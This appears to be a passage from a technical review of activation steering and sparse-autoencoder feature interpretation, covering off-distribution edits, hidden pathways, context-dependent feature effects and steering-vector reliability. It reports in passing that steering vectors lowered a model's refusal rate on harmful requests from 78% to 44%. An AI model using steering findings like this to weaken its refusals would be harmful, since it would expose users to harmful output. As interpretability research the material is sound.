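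An activation vector is off-distribution when no ordinary input would produce it. A feature can be inside its natural range while the whole vector is off-distribution, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r). Both values occur naturally, but the point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge. The paper also proves that some swap of this kind produces a point outside the natural set unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

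The same thing can happen with SAE features. For example, a Golden Gate Bridge feature could be set to half its maximum in a sentence about tax law. In text about the bridge, features for San Francisco or tourist attractions would probably be active as well. In the tax sentence they stay at zero, and ordinary input may never produce this combination.

A feature can also be pushed beyond its maximum while the activation vector stays close to one that text produces. Suppose two features have almost the same decoder direction, never exceed 5, and often reach 5 together. Setting one to 10 and the other to 0 puts the first at twice its maximum, but the resulting vector is nearly the same as the one text produces with both at 5. The later layers receive only the vector, so their output will also be nearly the same.

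### Extreme clamps in Claude and Llama

Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its observed maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. They also gave the model code that multiplied 1 by 2 and clamped a feature for addition functions to five times its maximum. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. The strength they needed differed from feature to feature.

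They suspect that large clamps are necessary because each clamp changes only one feature, whereas in ordinary text that feature would often be active together with several others of related meaning. If so, the large clamp makes up for the missing features, as in the case of the two near-identical directions, but only to the extent that the directions overlap. For example, if one direction is (1, 0) and the other is (0.8, 0.6), then both features at 5 give the vector (9, 3). Clamping only the first feature can produce the 9 but not the 3.

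At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The large-strength limit described earlier explains this at least roughly, but missing companion features don't.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) independently replicated the same basic behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using public SAEs for all 32 of its layers. With a coffee feature at a steering coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. A feature for regret and sadness needed a coefficient of 10, and one for phrases like "would have" needed 15. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little influence in late layers.

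Ronge and colleagues also found a usable middle range of strengths, similar to the one Anthropic reported. But they point out that Anthropic's test measures only whether steering damages the model's general abilities, so a feature that has little effect on anything could easily pass. They conclude that steering is fragile because it depends on the layer, the strength and the context. They chose their examples by hand, so their results show that such failures occur but not how often.

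The paper's coefficients are hard to compare with multiples of a feature's maximum. The paper describes the edited value as the SAE's normal output for the feature plus that output times the coefficient. Taken literally, this means a coefficient of 2 triples an active feature and leaves an inactive one at zero. So the coefficients alone are not enough to tell which of these edits went outside the natural range.

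### Hidden pathways

Some departures from the natural distribution are harmless. If an edit adds a vector v to h, and the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix M with Mv = 0, the edit doesn't change that layer's result. More generally, Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless to a claim about a computation if it doesn't change the computation's result. An edit that leaves the model's final output unchanged may still change what happens in the layers between, so it can be harmless to a claim about the output but not to a claim about those layers.

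The harmful cases involve what they call hidden pathways. These are units or directions that stay inactive on natural activations in a given context, but become active under an edit and influence the output. They construct a small network with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds the three units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural vectors. The steering vector δ, the mean of the A vectors minus the mean of the B vectors, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

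| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding δ changes the class of both B vectors to A. For B₁, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is off for all four natural vectors, so the edit produces the expected class through a pathway the network never uses on its own. A researcher who checked only the class would miss this and conclude that δ carries the information the network uses to recognise A. B₂ changes class through unit 1, which also fires for A₁. Grant and colleagues describe the edit as working only through a hidden pathway, but that is true only of B₁.

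As a check, they move the edited vector to the nearest weighted average of the natural A vectors. The class change then disappears, which they take as confirmation that the departure from the natural vectors caused it. But in this network, both edited vectors land on (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of A₁ and A₂. The network gives that point a score of 0, so it does not classify the average A vector as A. The check may therefore have removed the effect because an average of natural vectors need not be natural.

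An off-distribution edit can also work as intended in one context and fail in another, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They extend the network with a third class, C, whose score is unit 3 plus a context term c, minus 1. The score for A becomes unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3, the score for B is fixed at 0.25, and ties go to A. The edited B₁ scores 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and c − 0.5 for C. At c = 0.5 the network outputs A, as intended. At c = 1 it outputs C, which none of the four natural vectors would produce at that value of c. Testing only at c = 0.5 would not reveal this. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far an edit departs from natural activations and check whether its effect is sensitive to context.

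They also propose a partial remedy for distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a change of coordinates so that swapping part of one activation vector into another changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They add a penalty on the distance between the edited vector and the average of natural vectors that have the values the edit is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the edited vectors closer to the natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In a small synthetic network, training on the penalty alone cut the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned coordinates transferred better to held-out classes.

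They acknowledge that hidden pathways may remain even when the departure is smaller. The penalty also targets an average, which could be a poor choice when the natural vectors are as scattered as A₁ and A₂. And it works by training the directions, but an SAE's decoder directions are already fixed when a researcher starts steering.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Copying a natural value from another input does not remove the problem. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues demonstrated an illusion that affects subspace patching, which replaces the part of an activation vector along a chosen direction with the corresponding part from another input. According to Grant and colleagues, the illusion requires both a direction that later layers ignore and a dormant direction, which does not vary across the model's inputs but would change the output if it did.

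An example with two coordinates and invented numbers shows how copying an ordinary value from one natural input to another can create an activation that no natural input produces. Let p be 1 when the text mentions some concept and 0 otherwise, and suppose the later layers ignore p. Let q be 0 on every natural input, and suppose the output equals q. Natural activations are then (1, 0) with the concept and (0, 0) without it, and the output is always 0. Copying either p or q from the first activation to the second leaves the output at 0. Copying the component along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, gives (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output to 0.5. The diagonal then looks like the direction through which the concept affects the output, although the concept has no effect on the output in this model.

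Grant and colleagues discuss the illusion as a problem for DAS in particular. This makes sense because DAS trains its directions to affect the output, so its training would reward finding the diagonal. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a component along q would only make the reconstruction worse, since q never varies. Decoder directions should therefore be less prone to this illusion. This advantage shrinks if a researcher searches millions of features for those with the strongest steering effects, because that search again selects for effects on the output.

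### Measuring the departure

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move a model's vectors away from their natural values. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. All three methods produced vectors further from the natural ones than a natural baseline was. One method only replaced the original vectors with an SAE's reconstructions, without editing any feature. Reconstruction error alone can therefore move the vectors away from natural ones, which is another reason to add the error back.

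Edited activations sometimes stay close, by the measures used, to those the model produces. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 27B states its confidence in an answer by steering activations, restoring clean activations in a corrupted run, and replacing activations with averages. The edited vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the unedited ones and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. For comparison, the middle 90% of length ratios between unedited vectors from different questions ran from 0.90 to 1.11.

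The length result is reassuring, but the cosine result is weaker evidence than it seems. The middle 90% of cosines among the unedited pairs ran from 0.997 to 1.000, so a cosine of 0.99 would fall below that range. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a sideways displacement of about 14% of the vector's length, compared with about 8% at 0.997. If almost any two questions give a cosine near 1, their vectors must also share a large common part, so the cosine would barely change when the small part that differs does.

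Kumaran and colleagues' control position provides a stronger argument, which rules out generic disruption fairly convincingly. At layer 25, restoring the clean activation at the newline just after the answer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it one token later recovered none (−1.4%). The corrupted vectors at both positions had the same cosine similarity to the clean ones (0.999), so if the edits worked by generic disruption, they should have had similar effects. The comparison doesn't exclude a hidden pathway specific to the newline, because even a small departure can activate a unit near its threshold.

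These edits are also much smaller than those in many steering experiments, such as Yap's, where some of the added vectors were far larger than the residual stream. Published feature-steering results would be easier to interpret if they included the same two measurements alongside a natural baseline.

### Steering along a curve

If straight-line edits leave the set of activations the model naturally produces because that set is curved, a researcher could follow the curve instead. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations over questions with the same answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then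 moved the model's activation from one day's average to another's, either along the curve or in a straight line.

Along the curve, the model's probability moved through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural the outputs were by fitting a second curve to the model's unedited output distributions and adding up the distance from that curve along each path. A smaller total means more natural outputs.

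| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve was 2.8 times better. A reverse test searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the path it found matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, both values were lower, at 0.47 and 0.24.

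These experiments move between averages of activations and do not use SAE features, but the geometry applies to features too. Adding αd moves the activation in a straight line. If the days of the week lie on a loop, the direction from Monday to Tuesday differs from the direction from Thursday to Friday. So in one context, a fixed decoder direction could keep the activation near values the model produces, while in another context the same strength could move it away from them.

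It isn't clear how many concepts have this kind of geometry. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) trained networks to learn the shape of the set of activations for behavioural traits such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking. They then divided the shortest distance within that shape by the straight-line distance. The ratio was often well above 1, and it differed between traits. Part of the excess may come from the method, which lengthens distances wherever the trained networks disagree, as they would where there is little data.

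Raval and colleagues then built a steering method that takes its steps in a curved coordinate system and maps the result back. On synthetic data with high curvature, its edited points ended up about a third as far from the data as those from linear steering. They also report that it steered two small language models better than the linear method did, mostly where the measured distortion was strong.

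To test a single feature, a researcher has to know the curve, which is difficult in practice. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the days in advance and measured only the next token. They say that abstract concepts such as flattery or refusal may need a different approach.

### What an effect outside the range is evidence for

When steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature makes Claude describe itself as a bridge, the experiment shows that adding that direction, at that strength, to those prompts causes that text. This may be all that matters to someone who wants to control a model, whether or not the model would ever reach that state by itself.

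An output label usually also implies that the feature pushes ordinary text in the same direction. A match between the off-distribution effect and the input label is some evidence for this. In the toy network, a hidden pathway could easily give the expected answer because there were only two answers. A language model can write many more things, so an accidental pathway would be much less likely to produce text about the right bridge.

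But there is another explanation for the match that doesn't rely on coincidence. As steering strength increases, the output depends more and more on the tokens that the unembedding matrix associates with d. A feature could therefore produce text on its own topic when clamped at ten times its maximum activation, even if later layers use it for something else, or hardly use it, at natural values.

If a feature has no effect within the range the model produces, it may contribute only together with the features usually active alongside it, as Templeton and colleagues suspect, or it may do nothing to the output. A researcher could test this by raising the whole group to values recorded together on real text. If the group produces the effect at these values and the effect shrinks when the feature is left out, the large clamp was making up for the absence of the other features. If the group has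 no effect, the clamped result probably depends on a state the model does not reach, and the label should give the strength along with the behaviour, as in "at ten times its maximum, makes the model write about the bridge".

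## How the effect of one feature differs between contexts

Ablating a feature is usually a much smaller edit than the extreme clamps just described, because it removes only what the feature added. Ablating the same feature in two texts can still change the logits differently. Whether one output label is accurate for both texts depends on whether the changes differ in size, sign or direction.

### Size, sign and direction

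Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, "France", "Japan" and "Spain", and an edit to a feature changes their logits by (2, −1, 0) in one context. In a second context, the same edit could have any of these effects:

| Change in the second context | What differs | Cosine similarity with (2, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, −3, 0) | size | 1 |
| (−2, 1, 0) | sign | −1 |
| (1, 2, 0) | direction | 0 |
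| (2, −1, 2) | direction, in part | 0.75 |

To compute the cosine similarity, a researcher multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists. The division removes all information about size, so the researcher has to compare the lengths separately.

The label "promotes France" is still true in the second context if only the size of the effect differs, but false if the sign differs. The change (1, 2, 0) is a mixed case because "France" gains 1 but "Japan" gains 2. If the three tokens were equally likely at first, the probability of "France" would fall from 33% to 24%.

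Some of the variation in effect size between contexts is because ablation removes more where the feature is more active. The feature's activation z is never negative, so ablation always moves the model's internal state in the same direction. If the effect changes sign between contexts, the later layers must have caused the change.

With many contexts, the average cosine similarity over all pairs no longer separates the cases. It helps to scale every effect to length 1 and ask what share of the total squared length a single straight line through the origin can capture. For 64 contexts, four idealised patterns give:

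| Pattern | Average cosine over pairs | Share captured by the best line |
|---|---|---|
| all effects point the same way | 1 | 100% |
| half point one way, half the opposite way | −0.02 | 100% |
| half follow one direction, half another at right angles | 0.49 | 50% |
| every effect has its own direction, at right angles to the rest | 0 | 2% |

A feature's average effect across contexts is about zero if the effect reverses in half of them, or if it is different in every one. Finding the line that best fits the effects distinguishes these cases, because reversed effects lie along one line and unrelated effects do not.

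### Sorting one feature's effects into shapes

Hoang and colleagues used this idea to develop a procedure that assigns each feature a category. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using three SAEs trained on the residual stream after layer 12. Each SAE has 65,536 features, but they use different methods to keep most features at zero. The ReLU SAE uses a penalty during training. The TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest values on each token. The Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE fixes the number kept across a whole batch of tokens and nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

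For each feature they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, ablated it, and recorded the change in every logit at the position where the model gives its answer. They scaled the changes to length 1 and tried the following descriptions in order, keeping the first that fitted:

1. **One direction.** The average cosine over all pairs of contexts is at least 0.8.
2. **One axis.** A single line captures at least 80% of the squared length, and at least 15% of the contexts lie on each side of it.
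3. **Several directions.** The effects fall into two to four clusters, each holding at least 10% of the effects, with an average cosine of at least 0.7 inside each cluster.
4. **A low-dimensional span.** A space of 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions captures at least 90% of the squared length.
5. **Low-dimensional variation around an average.** After subtracting the average effect, at least 10% of the squared length remains, and 2, 3 or 4 dimensions capture at least 80% of that remainder.

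The order matters because a feature with one direction would also fit a low-dimensional span, which is a less informative description. A feature that fits none of the five can still get a looser label, such as "diffuse" if its effects spread over many dimensions. If no looser label fits, the feature is labeled "undefined". Features with fewer than eight usable effects get no category.

### Features for facts and features for operations

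Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features from pointer-like ones, using terms from programming, where a variable can hold a value or a pointer to the value's location. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains.

The prompts for value-like features look like "The city of Paris is located in the country of", which the model should complete with "France". To find the features involved, the researchers used a method that copies feature values from a prompt about Tokyo into the one about Paris. The method learns which features to copy so that the answer becomes "Japan" while other facts, such as the city's language, stay the same.

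In one task for pointer-like features, the model sees a random word sequence such as "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged", then other words, then "attorney impair georgia all berry" again. The right answer is "enlarged", the word that came next the first time. Three more tasks are applying a labelling scheme defined in the prompt, completing rules about invented words, and translating. Translation is a mixed case because the model needs both the prompt's instructions and knowledge of the words. For each task, the researchers selected features that were active in at least 90% of the examples, whatever the answer was.

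| Features | Total | One direction | Low-dimensional structure | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14.0%) | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36.3%) | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30.3%) | 452 | 759 |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 (1.3%) | 74 | 159 |

The totals for value-like features include only those with enough usable effects. The 26 features that don't appear in any column had one axis or several directions.

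Value-like features have more orderly effects, mostly in that those effects stay within a few dimensions. Effects along a single direction are about equally rare in every group, and if anything slightly more common among pointer-like features (3 of 239, against 25 of 10,632). Hoang and colleagues suggest why a fact about France might need more than one direction. Removing the feature could favour another country, shift the language towards Spanish, or change the grammar, depending on the sentence.

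### What the counts can support

The large undefined group weakens some of these conclusions more than others. Hoang and colleagues describe pointer-like features as mostly diffuse. This is true of the features that received a category, 74 of which were diffuse out of 80, but not of all 239, and they warn readers not to extend the claim to the rest. The finding that single directions are rare is safer, because features were labeled "undefined" only after failing the test for one direction.

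That test is strict, however. Suppose a feature's effect in each context is the sum of two parts of equal length. One part always raises "France", and the other is different each time and at right angles to everything else. The average cosine between pairs of effects is 0.5, so the feature fails all five tests, even though "promotes France" would be a fair label for it. The same feature scores about 0.71 on a graded measure like Duan's, which compares each effect with the average effect. If the effects are of similar size, the threshold of 0.8 over pairs corresponds to about 0.89 on that measure.

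Another weakness of cosine similarity, as Hoang and colleagues define it, is that it includes shifts shared by all logits, which softmax cancels. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so even a tiny shared shift can change the cosine substantially. Suppose an ablation lowers one token's logit by 5 in two contexts, and also moves all logits up by 0.01 in one context and down by 0.01 in the other. The two edits have the same effect on the probabilities, but their cosine similarity is about −0.01, which would normally indicate unrelated effects. Nobody knows how often this happens in practice. Subtracting the average logit change in each context before comparing would remove the problem.

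The groups also match their names only roughly. The method for finding value-like features selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, a fifth of its dictionary, and it is unlikely that all of these are about countries. The count of 239 pointer-like features includes repeats, because a feature selected in two tasks is counted twice. For example, the overlap that Hoang and colleagues report for the TopK SAE implies that four of its five copying features were also selected in the labelling task.

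These results all come from one model, one layer and the logits at one position. Hoang and colleagues point out that a feature with scattered effects on the logits could still have an orderly effect a layer or two after the edit. They propose repeating the analysis layer by layer to see where the effects begin to spread.

### Removing a whole group at once

Scattered effects might mean that the pointer-like features don't do much. To check, Hoang and colleagues ablated all the features selected for a task at once, at the last token of the prompt, and measured how often the model still gave the right answer. They used only prompts that the unedited model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. As a control, they ablated 20 other feature sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features were active.

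Removing the nine TopK features for the labelling task cut accuracy to 18.4%, while the matched controls left it at 93.6% on average. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the task's features reduced accuracy more than the controls did. The smallest drop was 4.3 percentage points, for copying with the ReLU SAE, and the largest was 82.1 points, for the rules about invented words with the Matryoshka SAE.

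So these groups matter to the tasks even though almost none of their members has a stable direction. The result applies to the groups, and removing a single member may have little effect, for reasons covered in the next section. The result also doesn't show what the groups do. It would be the same whether their features help the model find the answer in the prompt or just help it give any short answer.

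### Does a changing direction mean a changing function?

A feature can have a stable meaning without a stable direction in the logits, because its meaning can be a rule for choosing tokens, such as "the word that came next last time", as well as a fixed list of tokens. Hoang and colleagues use this to explain why pointer-like effects vary in direction between contexts. A feature that helps the model copy has to raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its two effects could have a cosine similarity of 0 although it does the same job in both.

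To test for such a rule, a researcher uses it to pick a token in each context, then measures how much the edit changes that token's logit relative to the others. If the rule picks "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the other, and removing the feature lowers the relative logit of each by 2, the measured effect is −2 in both prompts.

Such a test is needed because it could fail. Hoang and colleagues compare effects only with each other, which barely distinguishes a feature that follows a rule from one that disturbs the model differently in every prompt. Their account of copying fits the scattered effects and the joint ablations, but the scatter alone is not evidence for it. A researcher also has to fix the rule before looking at the effects, because anyone who can choose a new rule for each prompt can describe any set of effects as one function.

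### A function that survives a change of language

Translation is a stronger test, because changing the target language changes nearly every output token while the task stays the same. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that help the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B begin a translation. They searched in four settings, such as English to Chinese with English instructions and Chinese to Japanese with Chinese instructions. In each model, they found 22 features in all four settings.

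Nguyen and colleagues doubled or ablated each feature at the last token of the prompt and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. In Gemma 2, only one of the 22 features, in layer 10, behaved like a switch for translating. Doubling it raised COMET by 2.33 to 5.22 points in the four settings, and ablating it lowered COMET by 0.49 to 5.85 points. They then tested this feature in 23 settings covering six languages. Doubling it raised the score in every setting, by up to 7.46 points, and ablating it lowered the score in every setting.

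Gemma 3 also had a single such feature, in layer 20. Its effects had the expected sign in 22 of the 23 settings, though doubling the feature helped less, perhaps because the model already translated better. The exception was Arabic to English with Arabic instructions, where neither edit had a significant effect.

The output label "makes the model translate" describes these two features better than any list of tokens could. But all 23 settings are translation tasks, so they don't show whether the features do something else in other kinds of text. COMET also measures translation quality, not whether the model has begun to translate, so a feature that makes the model follow instructions more closely could raise the score too.

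The other 21 features in each model were active in all four settings and had passed a filter meant to select features with consistent effects. The filter keeps a feature if a single axis captures at least 95% of the variance in the changes that ablating it causes inside the model. Most of the 21 features still had small effects on translation, or effects whose sign depended on the languages. For example, doubling one layer-25 feature in Gemma 2 raised COMET by 1.67 points from English to Chinese and lowered it by 5.73 points from Chinese to English.

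Part of the explanation may be that an axis has no sign, so a feature that pushes in opposite directions in different contexts can easily pass the filter. Even if the sign were fixed, a stable direction at one point in the model would not guarantee a stable function, because later layers can turn the same internal change into different outputs. Conversely, a feature whose direction in the logits changes may still have a stable function.

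### The same question in a different format

Multiple-choice questions let a researcher change the context without changing its meaning. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, did this with Gemma 3 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters and eight datasets. They wrote each question in three formats, which differ in details such as whether an answer is labeled "A." or "(A)", and put the answers in several orders. Then they edited single SAE features by setting them to zero or to their average value, or by adding up to four standard deviations of their activation.

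The readout was the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer's letter minus the highest logit among the wrong answers' letters. The margin always uses the correct answer's letter, even when that letter changes, so a feature that helps the model find the right answer should raise the margin in every format and answer order.

The features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested moved the margin more than randomly chosen active features did, but the direction of the effect was not consistent across formats, answer orders or types of edit, and the features seldom changed the answer. They conclude that the features reflect context-dependent competition between answers, not the mechanism that produces errors.

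A feature's effect on the margin can also change sign even when its effect on the logits is stable. Suppose a feature always raises the logit of the letter A by 1. The margin rises by 1 when A is correct, falls by 1 when A is the strongest wrong answer, and may not change when A is neither. Nourbakhsh and colleagues removed features whose activation depended on the letter of the correct answer, but this filter doesn't test how a feature affects the logits. They also deliberately kept some features that pushed towards the correct letter in some questions and away from it in others, as long as the push was large. This choice probably accounts for some of the instability.

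Comparing whole lists of logit changes across contexts can miss a feature that follows a rule, and measuring against the correct answer can miss a feature that always promotes the same token. A researcher who reports only one of these measurements may call a feature unstable when a different kind of label would fit it.

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) first documented sign changes at scale for dense steering vectors in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and opinions, such as its willingness to accept correction. They added each vector at the last token, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 times its own length. For each question, they fitted a line to the difference between the logits of the desired answer and the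 other answer, against steering strength. A negative slope means steering pushes the model away from the behaviour the vector is meant to promote.

The size and sign of the slope varied between questions for every behaviour. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, and in some of these datasets the slopes formed two clusters instead of spreading around one value.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the answer format. The vectors worked better when the desired answer was under one particular letter, A or B depending on the dataset, even though the desired answer had been under each letter equally often when they built the vectors. Datasets with yes-or-no answers had a similar bias towards one of the two words. These biases accounted for much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

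A simple model shows how such a bias can reverse the sign of a vector's effect. Suppose that on every question, a vector adds 0.5 to the logit of the desired answer and 1 to the logit of A. The logit difference between the desired and undesired answers then rises by 1.5 when the desired answer is A and falls by 0.5 when it is B. If A and B are the desired answer equally often, the mean effect is +0.5, but steering backfires on half of the questions. The effects form two clusters, which differ only in which letter is the desired answer.

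Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) later measured how common the reversals are in Llama 2 7B, using 36 such datasets, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets, so steering is quite reliable for some behaviours.

A difference-of-means vector tends to work on new questions only when the individual differences in its training data point in similar directions. Braun (2026) concludes in his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

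Braun and colleagues also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors performed about equally well, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. Very different directions inside a model can therefore have similar effects on its answers.

### Curvature as an explanation

The most recent account of these reversals looks at how the model's response bends along different directions. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, start from a loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to a token that opens the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They compute how sharply this loss curves as the steering vector changes. If u is a direction of length 1, their main term for the curvature along u comes to

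curvature along u ≈ α² × average over inputs of Var(J(h)u)

J(h) is the sensitivity matrix from the small-step formula, evaluated at the steered activation, and Var is the variance of the entries of J(h)u, weighted by token probability. A direction is sharp if a small step along it changes the logits of likely tokens by very different amounts, and flat if it changes them all about equally or hardly at all.

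Researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviours at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. The 15 sharpest directions held only 1% to 5% of a difference-of-means vector's squared length, so the vector left after subtracting that part had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original. In text generated by the steered models, this trimmed vector beat the original in all 25 conditions tested. On Mistral, for example, the positive sentiment score at one layer was 0.67 with the original vector and 0.97 with the trimmed one.

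This is good evidence that a small part of a steering vector can cause much of the damage. The evidence about sign is less clear. Azizi and colleagues also steered with only the sharp part, scaled up to full length, and report that this reversed the behaviour in all 36 conditions, on 53% to 100% of inputs. But random directions gave reversal rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and the sharp part exceeded 86% in only 17 of the 36.

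A random direction should push about half of the inputs the wrong way, so these high rates need an explanation. Azizi and colleagues define the shift as the probability of the desired token minus that of an undesired one, and count an input as reversed when the result is negative. Taken literally, this definition counts an input as reversed if the model already preferred the undesired token, even if steering changed nothing.

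Some of their results also don't match their theory. They argue that sharp directions have erratic effects because J(h) varies from input to input. But high curvature by itself only means large effects, and the average over inputs hides whether those effects agree in sign. On refusals of harmful requests, the sharp part had the wrong sign for Llama on 100% of inputs at all three layers, so by this measure its effect was consistently the opposite of what the researcher wants, not erratic.

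Flipping a steering vector that has the wrong sign does not always fix it. On three of the four behaviours, Azizi and colleagues found models for which the difference-of-means vector had the wrong sign, so they tried the flipped version. Qwen, one of the three models, refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. Steering at layer 10 with a vector meant to increase refusals lowered this to 44%, and the flipped vector lowered it to 68%. The average of the two changes is a drop of 22 points, which is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the vector's sign. The sign shifts the result by 12 points in either direction. Most of the damage therefore came from steering in either direction, as expected from curvature, because a curved response has a part that is the same for v and −v. With the sharp part removed, the vector raised refusals to 98%.

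These experiments use dense vectors, but the same calculation would work for an SAE's decoder direction. A researcher could subtract the sharp part and steer with the rest. This would not help with labelling, because the feature still adds the full direction to the model's activations. The sharp part's effect in a given context is therefore part of the feature's effect on the output there, and the label has to account for it.

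## Why amplifying a feature and removing it can give different answers

To test whether a feature makes a model talk about bridges, a researcher can amplify the feature and see whether the model starts mentioning bridges, or remove it while the model processes text about bridges and see whether the mentions stop. These experiments often give different answers, partly because they usually edit the model by different amounts and on different texts. They also test different claims, so their results could differ even if the edits were the same size.

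### Sufficiency and necessity

Amplifying a feature on inputs that lack a behaviour tests whether the feature is sufficient at one strength, that is, whether setting the feature to that value produces the behaviour. Ablating the feature on inputs that have the behaviour tests whether the feature is necessary, that is, whether the behaviour disappears without it.

A toy model shows how amplifying a feature and removing it can give different answers. Suppose features A and B each have the value 0 or 2 on natural inputs, and the behaviour appears when A + B reaches a threshold.

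| Edit | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise A from 0 to 2 while B is 0 | behaviour appears | no change |
| Lower A from 2 to 0 while B is 2 | no change | behaviour disappears |
| Raise A from 0 to 4 while B is 0 | behaviour appears | behaviour appears |

With a threshold of 2, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B alone also produces the behaviour. With a threshold of 4, A is necessary but not sufficient, because the behaviour requires both features. In the last row, A is at twice its natural maximum, and the behaviour appears under either threshold. Strong steering can therefore make a feature look sufficient even when it is not sufficient at its natural values.

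### Edits of different sizes in different contexts

Ablation moves the activations by −z along the decoder direction, where z is the feature's current value, while amplification often moves them by several times the feature's maximum. The two effects can therefore differ in size even if every layer is linear. Suppose a feature raises a token's logit by 0.05 per unit in every context, has a maximum of 10, and has the value 2 in some sentence. Ablating it lowers the logit by 0.1. Clamping it to five times its maximum adds 48 units and raises the logit by 2.4. A researcher might call the feature negligible after the first experiment and powerful after the second, although the effect per unit is the same in both. Dividing each effect by the change in the feature's value would remove the difference here, but only because this example is linear.

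Amplification and ablation experiments also use different contexts. Ablating a feature does nothing where the feature is inactive, but researchers often amplify a feature in those contexts to see whether it can introduce its topic, so the two experiments may have no prompts in common.

Averaging over all tokens widens the difference between amplifying a feature and removing it. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, and ablating it lowers the correct token's logit by 1 on each of them, the average drop over all tokens is only 0.01. The effect of adding the decoder direction at every position isn't diluted this way, because that edit changes every token.

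### Features that share a job

A large SAE dictionary often has several features for something that a smaller dictionary represents with one. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) cites measured averages of about 1.5 to 3 features per concept.

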